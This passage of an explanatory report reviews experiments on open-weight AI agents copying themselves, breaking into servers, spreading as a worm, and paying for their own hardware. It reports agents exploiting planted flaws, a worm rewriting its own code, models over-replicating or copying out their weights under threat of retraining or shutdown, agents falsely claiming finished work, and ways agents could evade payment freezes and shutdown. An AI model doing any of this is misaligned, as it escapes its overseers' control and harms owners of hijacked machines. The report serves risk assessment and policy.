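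The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but copies already downloaded would keep running, as they would under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

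## Can open-weight agents copy themselves without help?

Open-weight agents can copy themselves without help in laboratory tests. Since 2025, researchers have watched agents copy their weights and harness to another machine and start a working copy there. In one 2026 test, the first copy made a second, and the second made a third. These results give some support to the European Union's decision to list self-replication as a risk. But in every test, the researchers had removed obstacles that an agent would meet on the open internet, and which obstacles they removed varied by team.

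"Without help" means that nobody assists the agent while it copies itself. A person may still have started the agent and told it to copy itself, as researchers did in most of these tests.

### The 2023 tests

The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made the first detailed attempt to answer this question in 2023, before the team became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested how close three agents built on GPT-4 and one built on Anthropic's Claude were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with that ability could earn money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something failed. The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights, since somebody else might already have leaked them, so it fits open-weight models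 well.

The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to running a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The researchers designed all of them to be easier than real replication, and for most they supplied any accounts the agent needed. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and based its email on what it found.

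The team concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild, but warned that its tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

### Testing the skills one at a time

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has many more tasks, with 86 across 20 families. It tests four skills separately, from obtaining resources to keeping access to new machines. The agents attempt the tasks in a sandbox with simulated cloud companies and payment services. In one task, the agent has to open a cloud account. In another, it has to install copies of itself on several machines, and the test checks whether a copy can do the same.

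AISI tested seven leading models and measured how often each completed a task at least once in ten attempts. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency, but poor at setting up an agent that would keep running. None could fake the identity documents needed to pass a simple customer check.

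According to AISI, a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still be unable to. One reason is that a model with an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts succeeds in only about 7 percent of single attempts. If replication took four steps of that difficulty and allowed one attempt at each, the model would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries. A real agent can often try again, but a cloud company may lock the account after a clumsy first attempt.

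The steps also depend on one another. When each step is tested separately, the agent starts with clear instructions and everything it needs. In a real attempt, it has to carry passwords, addresses and unfinished work from one step to the next, perhaps for hours, and an early mistake may not show up until much later.

The scores may also understate the danger. Some models quit early, claimed to have finished work they had not started, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. An agent running on an open-weight model also does not need to steal its weights, or to pass a customer check if it breaks into machines instead of renting them. Failure on those two parts of *RepliBench* is therefore little reassurance about a self-hosted agent.

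Scores on *RepliBench* have risen quickly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were still best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence and stay undetected.

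As of late November 2026, AISI had published no newer self-replication score. Its 2026 tests focused on related skills, such as escaping from sandboxes and carrying out multi-stage network attacks. In one test, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated network attack from start to finish. The 60 percent figure is therefore more than a year old and almost certainly too low for the models now on sale.

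### Copying onto a machine supplied by the researchers

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole task instead. They gave 32 models the same harness and asked each agent to create a running copy of itself. The models had between about one billion and 123 billion parameters. The team mainly chose models with downloadable weights so that a copy could run without a provider.

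Each agent began with login details for a mock cloud service, which gave it a second virtual machine with one data-centre processor. The agent had to move its files there, install the missing software, and start both the model and the harness. The researchers counted a trial as a success if both programs were running at the end and the copy answered a greeting. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours.

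Each of the 32 models had ten trials, and 11 succeeded in copying themselves at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 40 to 89 percent. Models with higher general test scores also tended to copy themselves more often, and this overall pattern is more reliable than the rate for any single model.

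In a harder variant, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a target machine with missing software, busy network connections or too little disk space. The model installed the software, stopped other programs and deleted files to make room.

However, the team made the task much easier than replication in the wild. It supplied the target machine, the login details and a suitable processor. The agent's folder contained scripts for starting the model, although it had to find them and work out how to use them. Both virtual machines were on the same physical server, so the weights never crossed the internet.

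These conditions help explain why the evidence conflicts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges that the Fudan results make autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and that *RepliBench* makes it "weakly implausible". Its overall verdict, "speculative", rests on those two studies. But *RepliBench* asked models to set up lasting copies from scratch, whereas the Fudan agents only had to get one copy running with scripts already on the disk. A model could easily do well on the Fudan task and badly on *RepliBench*. As the review also points out, neither study showed an agent getting through a realistic series of obstacles and continuing to replicate.

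### Breaking in first

Unlike the Fudan agents, which already had permission to use the target machine, the agents in the experiments Palisade published in May 2026 had to break in. Air and colleagues gave each agent the name and address of a server running a web application with one deliberate, fairly simple security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details for the machine, and install a working model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

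The team tested four open-weight Qwen models and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The closed models couldn't, because their weights stay on the developers' servers, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Results for eight of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
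|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

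Qwen3.6-27B had the best result of the open-weight models, making a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs (33 percent) in which it did not refuse. If refusals count as failures, it succeeded in 16 of 59 runs (27 percent). The higher rate is the better measure of what the model can do, since someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The lower rate is closer to what a person would get from the model as downloaded. Refusals were erratic. In later stages, Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of 114 runs against one target, but in 327 of 421 runs in the next stage.

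Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate is for installing a different, weaker model, not for copying itself. The copy it left behind was a Qwen agent that Anthropic could not switch off. The figure suggests how often an open-weight agent might succeed at copying itself once it is as capable as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks, and *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests.

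Breaking in was often easier than copying the weights and starting the model. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, transferred the weights in 35 of the 36 runs in which it took part. Most of the improvement was therefore in ordinary system administration. Qwen3.6-27B had trouble both breaking in and producing a working copy. It broke in in 28 of 48 runs and transferred the weights in 27 of those, but failed to start the model in 11 of the 27.

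Many of the failures look fixable. Air and colleagues attribute most of those that followed a successful break-in to slow transfers or to the agent running out of context, the text a model can take into account at once. They used general-purpose harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for the task, so a harness built for the task or a fine-tuned model might well get better results.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, found a similar divide between large and small models in a related skill. It tested whether models could write a program that copies itself, and counted a success only if a copy of the copy also worked. Five leading models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. All 18 of the smaller or more heavily compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines failed. Writing such a program is a different task from breaking into a server,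 but both results suggest that around 30 billion parameters is near the minimum size needed to succeed.

### From one copy to a chain

An agent can keep spreading only if its copies can also copy themselves. Palisade tested this in two ways.

In the first, the researchers saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, restarted it and pointed the new copy at another target. Qwen3.5-122B's copies succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third, excluding refusals. The copies were about as good at breaking in as the original, so most of the drop in success again came after the break-in.

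The second test used four rented machines from different cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there, and passed on the prompt. The American copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no instructions for exploiting any of them. The model reached the other three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

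One chain proves that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often. If every step succeeded a third of the time, as the first step did in the main tests, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete a chain of three about once in 27 tries. The researchers had also set up the targets so that the next one was always reachable under the same name, had an exploitable flaw, and had a processor large enough for the model.

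### A worm that had to find its own targets

The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built started with no information about the network it was attacking, which made its task harder in one respect. It had to find the machines, identify a vulnerability in each, take control, and launch a copy of itself. The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor.

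The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and placed working copies on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most. The researchers checked each machine independently to confirm that a copy was running, rather than relying on the worm's logs, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code.

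The worm succeeded more through repeated attempts than through skill. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine worked. The failures usually happened because the model chose a sensible attack but made a mistake in the code. When one copy failed, another could try the same machine later and might take a different approach. The worm had a week and no one was trying to stop it, so it could succeed despite many failures. A defender who noticed the first failed attempts would have had a good chance to intervene.

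The definition of a copy was also different. Only five of the 33 machines were set up to represent hosts with graphics processors, so at least 15 of the 20 copies in an average run were on machines that could not have run the model themselves. Those copies contained the harness but not the weights, so outside the test they would have needed another infected machine to run the model.

Even the copies on the five larger machines did not run their own model in the main experiment. The researchers served the model from a shared pool so that they could run several test networks at once with 30 graphics processors. In a separate test on machines with real graphics processors attached, the worm set up the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single infected machine.

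The worm also had more help from its software than Palisade's agents did. An early version often failed to install itself, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the copying and left the model to handle failures. With those tools, the worm launched a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. The added tools make the experiment weaker evidence of what a model can work out for itself, but they don't weaken it as evidence of what a criminal could build, since criminals can write tools too.

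### How much the laboratory conditions matter

Critics of these experiments make four main objections, and they are not equally serious.

The most obvious limitation of the Palisade and worm experiments is that the flaws were planted. Every target had at least one weakness that the researchers knew an attacker could exploit. Real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones, so an agent would waste much of its time on attacks that fail. But the weaknesses were of common types, and the worm's network included several that real attackers have used. AI agents can also get into a real company's systems that nobody has prepared for them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's production servers in July 2026, though they used a stronger model than any that Palisade tested.

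The use of named targets is a bigger limitation for Palisade's test than for the worm's, because the worm found its own. Even so, a small network where every machine is vulnerable is a poor model of the internet. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for replication in the wild is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with the right processors, but they did not test that step. If, for illustration, one reachable server in a thousand was exploitable and had the right processors, and the agent succeeded with a third of those, it would have to examine about 3,000 servers for each new copy. Ordinary malware scans far more than that, but an agent that had to reason at length about each server would need a lot of time or processing power.

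No security team was looking for the agents in these studies, and no software blocked them. Active defences would lower the success rates, but none of the studies measured by how much. The tests also stopped before anyone tried to remove the copies. The Fudan trials ended with a greeting, Palisade's chain ended after three steps, and the worm test ended after a week.

Better hacking does less to overcome the shortage of suitable processors than any other obstacle to self-copying. Every target in Palisade's experiments and every machine the Fudan team provided could run the model, but few servers on the internet can. An agent that breaks into a machine without enough memory can't run its model there, so it would need to use one running elsewhere. This constraint loosens mainly when capable models shrink or suitable processors become more common, and both are happening. Qwen3.5-122B needed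 two Nvidia H100 chips, while Qwen3.6-27B did better with a single older A100 and could probably run on a top gaming card.

Some of the conditions made copying harder for the agents. Palisade used models as downloaded, without removing their tendency to refuse requests, and the worm used a model that was already out of date. AISI found in 2026 that agents score higher when testers give them more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can miss abilities that a patient operator would find.

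The experiments are good evidence that open-weight agents can carry out each technical step of replication and can sometimes carry them out in sequence. They are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on the internet. To estimate that from a 33 percent success rate against a prepared server, we would need to know how many servers resemble it and how many of their owners would notice.

### Being able to copy and being inclined to

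All the results so far concern whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so unasked. A test of one provides almost no evidence about the other. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only ability, so when an agent refused a task, a staff member replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of whether agents are inclined to replicate. The researchers put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and gave each model ten trials per scenario. Nobody told the agents to replicate. In the first scenario, the service became overloaded, and the normal remedy was to run more copies of it. The agent was part of the service, so the researchers counted this as self-replication and recorded whether the agent made more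 copies than the job required.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 would both have scored perfectly on a test of ability alone, but Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials, 66 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with 20 copies in total and never made too many.

In the second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of its ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none, the reverse of their order in the first scenario. An agent could also "escape" by setting up a separate version of the service that the process was not shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven trials, but many models only added copies to the version that was being shut down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory,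 reports a similar pattern. Mistral Small 3.1 made copies in every trial and never escaped.

The study by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence that agents readily copy themselves when copying is a convenient way to do an assigned job. The agents were told to keep a service running and had permission to manage the cluster, whose own software made the copies at their request. Making six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, but it is very different from breaking into a stranger's server. The study's conclusion that more than half of the models show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication is therefore too strong for what it measured.

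Some of the paper's other comparisons are too small to support much. When the researchers told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, the number of trials in which it made copies fell from nine out of ten to two. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, the number rose to three. The paper treats this one-trial increase as a sign that threats to an agent's survival can weaken its restraint.

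Pan and colleagues also report that an agent copied itself to another machine without being explicitly told to. They told the agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-72B, that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system running throughout. This was one trial of one model, and the request came close to asking for a copy.

Stronger pressure can produce more worrying behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt's team trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The researchers had designed the situation to bring out this behaviour.

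Models showed little sign of trying to copy themselves outside such situations. In December 2025 AISI reported no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously, even though the models' ability to do so had risen sharply. The agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI also did not try to copy their weights.

That finding deserves less confidence than it did a year ago. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither case involved self-replication, but agents that take drastic, unauthorised steps to finish a task might eventually copy themselves for the same reason.

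### When a person starts the agent on purpose

An agent's own inclination to copy itself matters much less if its operator wants it to spread. The operator can supply the goal, as Palisade's researchers did with one prompt. If the model refuses, the operator can retrain it or choose another. Even a model that refuses 99 times in 100 offers little protection when the operator can try 100 times in private and needs only one run to work.

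Open weights make this difference larger because the risk depends on the behaviour of the least cautious person who downloads the model. AISI's finding about spontaneous attempts is therefore relevant to accidents, such as an agent that starts copying itself during legitimate work, but gives almost no reassurance about deliberate release.

A willing operator also weakens some of the objections about realism. The experiments forbade human help because they were testing autonomy, but a criminal has no reason to follow that rule. The operator could give the agent a list of vulnerable servers, provide the first few machines, and restart it when it got stuck. With that help, an agent that fails two times in three on its own might be good enough. The help leaves traces that may lead police to the operator, but arresting the operator would not stop copies that no longer needed help.

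An agent's inclinations still affect what it does after release. An operator may intend the agent to stay within one company's network, or to stop after a week, and the copies may not comply. The experimental worm rewrote parts of its own code to get past obstacles without being told to improve itself. Its containment controls were outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them. Someone who released a worm on the internet would have no such outside controls.

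### The experiments side by side

The results are not points on a single scale, because the agents began with different access and the researchers counted different things as success.

| Study | Models | Access at the start | Task and measure of success | Result | What was made easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Four agents on GPT-4 and Claude | Accounts for most tasks | 12 tasks simpler than replication, judged by a person | Only the easiest completed | Staff overrode refusals |
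| AISI, *RepliBench*, 2025 | Seven leading models | Varies by task | 20 families of separate skills; at least one success in ten attempts | Best model above 50% in 15 families | Simulated services; no need to join the steps |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 32 models, mainly open-weight | Login details for a second virtual machine | Start a copy that answers a greeting | 11 models succeeded at least once in ten trials | Machine, processor and start-up scripts supplied |
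| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Four open-weight and six closed models | Name and address of a vulnerable server | Break in and start a copy that answers requests | Qwen3.6-27B: 16 of 48 non-refusing runs, 16 of 59 in all | One simple flaw, no defences, suitable processor |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | One open-weight model | One infected machine and outside processors | Spread through an unknown network of 33 machines in seven days | Copies on 20.4 machines on average over 15 runs | Flaws on every machine, no defences, copying tools, shared processors |
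| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 21 open-weight and closed models | Permission to manage a cluster | Keep a service running; measures unprompted copying | More than half tended to make too many copies | The cluster's software did the copying |

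## Can an agent obtain and pay for its own hardware?

In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the processors and paid for them. An agent on the open internet would have to rent hardware, find someone willing to host it, or take over other people's machines. METR raised this problem in its November 2024 "rogue replication" threat model. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent has to keep getting hardware for as long as it runs, and an unpaid bill can stop it, just as a revoked key can.

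A modest income would now cover the cheapest suitable hardware. There is much less evidence that an agent can earn that income steadily and without help, though an agent running on an enthusiast's home computer doesn't need any.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It acquires and spends enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down. And it can change its tools and strategies when conditions change. The paper arranges these properties into four levels:

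| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and hardware that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, spend it and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Persistent through copies | Rent new machines and restart itself there | Defenders remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
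| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code | Several hosts and services act together |

An agent doesn't have to reach these levels in order, and the second matters only for agents that pay for their hardware. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built spread from machine to machine without earning anything, because it was designed to use its victims' processors.

### The funding condition

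An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost. Qu and colleagues write this as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs on the right are, in order, running the model, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and repeated attempts. If an agent rents a processor and runs its own weights on it, the first and third costs largely merge into one bill.

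Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour. Renting it around the clock would cost an agent $24 to $48 a day, or $720 to $1,440 in a 30-day month. If tools, fees and failed attempts add $5 a day, the agent has to earn $29 to $53 a day to break even.

Stronger models cost more to run. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same price per chip, the rent would be at least $780 a day. Compressed weights would need fewer chips. One set of chips can also serve many copies of the harness, which lowers the cost per agent, although the first copy has to pay the whole rent by itself.

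The largest closed models would presumably be even harder to host. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a sceptic named Watkins says that anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself for now because of the resources required.

Breaking even on average is also not enough, because an agent's income varies while its rent is fixed. Suppose an agent starts with $100, gains $10 on a good day and loses $10 on a bad one. If good and bad days are equally likely, the agent meets the funding condition exactly but will eventually run out of money. If 55 percent of days are good, its chance of ever running out is (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13 percent. Starting with $200 cuts that to about 2 percent. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to keep a reserve.

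The surplus also limits how fast an agent that pays for its hardware can multiply. In the 55 percent case, the agent gains an average of $1 a day, so it needs about 100 days to save the $100 to start one copy with the same amount. An agent that steals its hardware doesn't need to save this money first.

### What agents earn

Few earnings figures have been reported, but Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in one week, through a platform that pays its writers. That is about ten cents a post and $29 a day, which matches the lowest break-even figure above.

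These earnings cover only one week, though, and people are more likely to publicise an agent that made money than one that made none. The platform could also have closed the account at any time. If thousands of agents did the same, the income from each post would probably fall, because readers have limited time for automated blog posts.

Freelance work would be a more reliable source of income. In 2025, the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, found that leading agents completed very few of them. Manus, a commercial agent, completed 2.5 percent to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to what they could earn today.

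An agent with a low success rate can still cover its rent if each attempt costs little. If each job pays $100 and the agent succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, it earns an average of $2.50 per attempt and needs 10 to 20 attempts a day to rent an A100. At a 20 percent success rate, it needs one to three. But clients leave reviews, so an agent that fails 39 clients out of 40 won't keep its account for long and would probably lose it before running out of money.

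Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. Small early mistakes build up over a long job. Developers also lack a comprehensive benchmark that measures income and expenses together, so an agent can score well on a job that costs more than it pays. Costs vary widely. OpenClaw can use very large amounts of text for each task, while the developer of the MiniMax M2.5 model reports running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations.

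These measures leave out crime, which may be the more realistic source of income for an agent with no legal identity. Zhou and Freeman, who studied replication for Anthropic, mention a model that "scams people for compute credits" as one possible form of replicator, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Compute credits are prepaid server time, so an agent that obtained them would not need to convert stolen money into a form that a cloud company accepts. A stolen cloud account would also avoid that step, because the bill goes to the victim.

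### Agents that fund themselves already

Some agents already pay their own running costs on blockchains, which are shared records maintained by thousands of independent computers without a central operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents raise money by launching their own small cryptocurrencies, called tokens, and use it to stay running and to create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived and others died out under market pressure. Agents also learned to exploit quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants came to behave differently from one another.

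Spore.fun shows that software can receive money, pay for its own inference and produce successors without a person approving each step. It is weaker evidence that agents can earn a steady income, because people who buy an agent's token may only hope to resell it at a higher price, and that kind of income can disappear in a week. But a speculator's money buys as much computing as a client's, so a short craze could pay for months of running time.

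Running out of money stops an agent of this kind but doesn't destroy it. Hu and Fangting point out that it "can only go bankrupt" and that anyone who sends it funds can start it again, even decades later. If the agent stopped paying for an ordinary rented server, the cloud company would eventually delete its files, but a copy stored elsewhere could still be restarted.

Hu and Fangting's paper is mainly speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and it sometimes makes these agents seem harder to stop than they are. The agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The seal protects an agent's keys, but the owner can still unplug the machine. Unplugging one machine is less effective on a decentralised network, because the agent can move to others. Stopping it then depends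 on enough owners refusing to host it, or on the agent being unable to pay them.

### What payment companies can and cannot freeze

Payment controls are suited to controlling agents that rent hardware, because rent is due continually. An agent renting an A100 with $100 in reserve has two to four days to replace any lost income. To apply them, whoever holds or issues the money only has to know which account or address belongs to the agent.

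How much they can do depends on the form the money takes:

| Form of money | Who can freeze it | What the agent may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at a bank or payment company | The company | Open an account elsewhere, if it can pass the checks |
| Cryptocurrency held by an exchange | The exchange, which controls the keys | Use any funds it keeps elsewhere |
| Major stablecoins in the agent's own wallet | The issuer, which can block an address | Spend other currencies in the same wallet |
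| Bitcoin or ether in the agent's own wallet | Nobody | Pay any seller who accepts it |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep its price fixed, usually at one dollar. This makes it convenient for paying rent on hardware, since a sudden fall in price is unlikely to leave the agent short. But the largest issuers can block individual addresses, which would freeze the agent's savings. The agent can avoid this risk by holding a cryptocurrency that no company can freeze, but it would then need a larger reserve because the price is more volatile.

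Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the network's own rules. Reversing a transaction at that level takes extraordinary agreement. In 2016, halting The DAO, a rogue program on Ethereum, required a disputed change to the whole network. No authority could plausibly ask for such a change each time an agent defrauded somebody of a few hundred dollars.

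Hu and Fangting therefore expect controls to move to the edges of the network. Websites can stop listing an agent's token, stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, and the services that feed outside information to blockchain programs can refuse to serve the agent. Delisting would badly hurt a Spore.fun-style agent, because such an agent depends on strangers finding and buying its token.

Companies that sell computing power are another point of control. A wallet that nobody can freeze is of little use for renting hardware if every cloud company checks who the customer is before accepting payment from it. However, some companies that sell servers and model access already accept cryptocurrency. Google's AP2 and a separate scheme, x402, are designed to let software authorise payments without a person. They could make control easier or harder, depending on whether they tie each payment to an accountable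 owner.

How the copies share money also affects how easily they can be stopped. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can draw on one wallet that the developer set up, or each copy can have a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into one it shares with the developer. If all the copies share one wallet, freezing it could stop every copy that rents its hardware. If they pay the developer a share, investigators can follow the payments to a person. Qu and colleagues expect both shared arrangements to appear before fully separate wallets, because sharing lets the developer profit. The first self-funding agents may therefore be easier to stop than later ones.

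Human helpers weaken all of these controls. None of the models that AISI tested in *RepliBench* in 2025 could fake the documents for a simple identity check, but an agent with money can pay somebody to pass one. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent hires people to complete biometric checks for it and acquires an owner who exists only on paper. That part is fiction, but criminals already recruit people to open bank accounts for them, and an agent could do the same.

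Payment controls also do nothing about hardware that the agent gets for free, whether from a thief or from a friend.

### Hardware at home

Owning a machine is much cheaper than renting one, if somebody will buy it, plug it in and leave it on. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist's computer built around three second-hand data-centre cards. The listed parts cost $1,042, not counting memory, storage, the case or cooling, which is about what it costs to rent an A100 for three to six weeks.

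This machine runs both of the small Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, in slightly compressed form. Qwen3.6-35B produces about 100 tokens a second. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself more successfully in those tests, produces about 24. Air and colleagues note that both models are below the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card.

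Even much older equipment works. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, describes a storage server from around 2013, worth less than $300 and with no graphics processor at all. It runs Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, at about reading speed. It takes in text at only 16 tokens a second, though, so an agent on this machine would need more than ten minutes to read a document of 10,000 tokens. The table includes the television boxes that Anthropic tested with the same Gemma model:

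| Hardware | Approximate cost | Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three used V100 cards | $1,042 plus memory, storage, case and cooling | Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 8.7 million |
| The same machine | The same | Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 2.1 million |
| Server from about 2013 | Under $300 | Gemma 4 26B | 5.2 | 450,000 |
| Fifteen Android TV boxes | $825 | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 | 34,000 |

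The funding condition is also much easier to meet at home. If the machine with three cards drew one kilowatt all day and electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $3.60 a day to run. The blogging agent's income is nearly eight times that. Many owners would happily pay for the electricity themselves, as they pay for other hobbies, and then the agent would not have to earn anything.

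An agent that relies on such an owner isn't self-sovereign, but this dependence helps containment only if the owner is willing to switch the agent off. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release self-sovereign agents for profit and others as open-ended experiments. A person with either motive could supply the first machine and leave the agent to look for more hardware.

### Fifteen television boxes

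In an October 2026 Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman of the company's Frontier Red Team asked whether an agent could run on cheap household devices, without their owners' consent and without data centres. They tested the parts of that scenario separately.

The first test was whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B started a model server on eight of nine types of machine, which ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac, a gaming PC and specialised data-centre chips. Later attempts could use notes left by earlier ones, which raised the success rate from about 45 percent to 84 percent in the best case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*. A conventional worm can't adapt to unfamiliar hardware like this, because its author has to prepare it for each type of device.

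The next test measured how well household devices can run a model. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes with four gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 a box, and split Gemma 4 26B among them. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, writing a 300-word email takes about 17 minutes. Findley's old server costs less than half as much as the boxes and runs the same model 13 times faster.

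The last test examined whether an agent could spread to other machines. Eight cloud machines imitated Android devices, each with an open debugging port and no password. The agent started on one and had to reach the others, transfer files and start a model server on each. When GLM-5.2 directed the work, the agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

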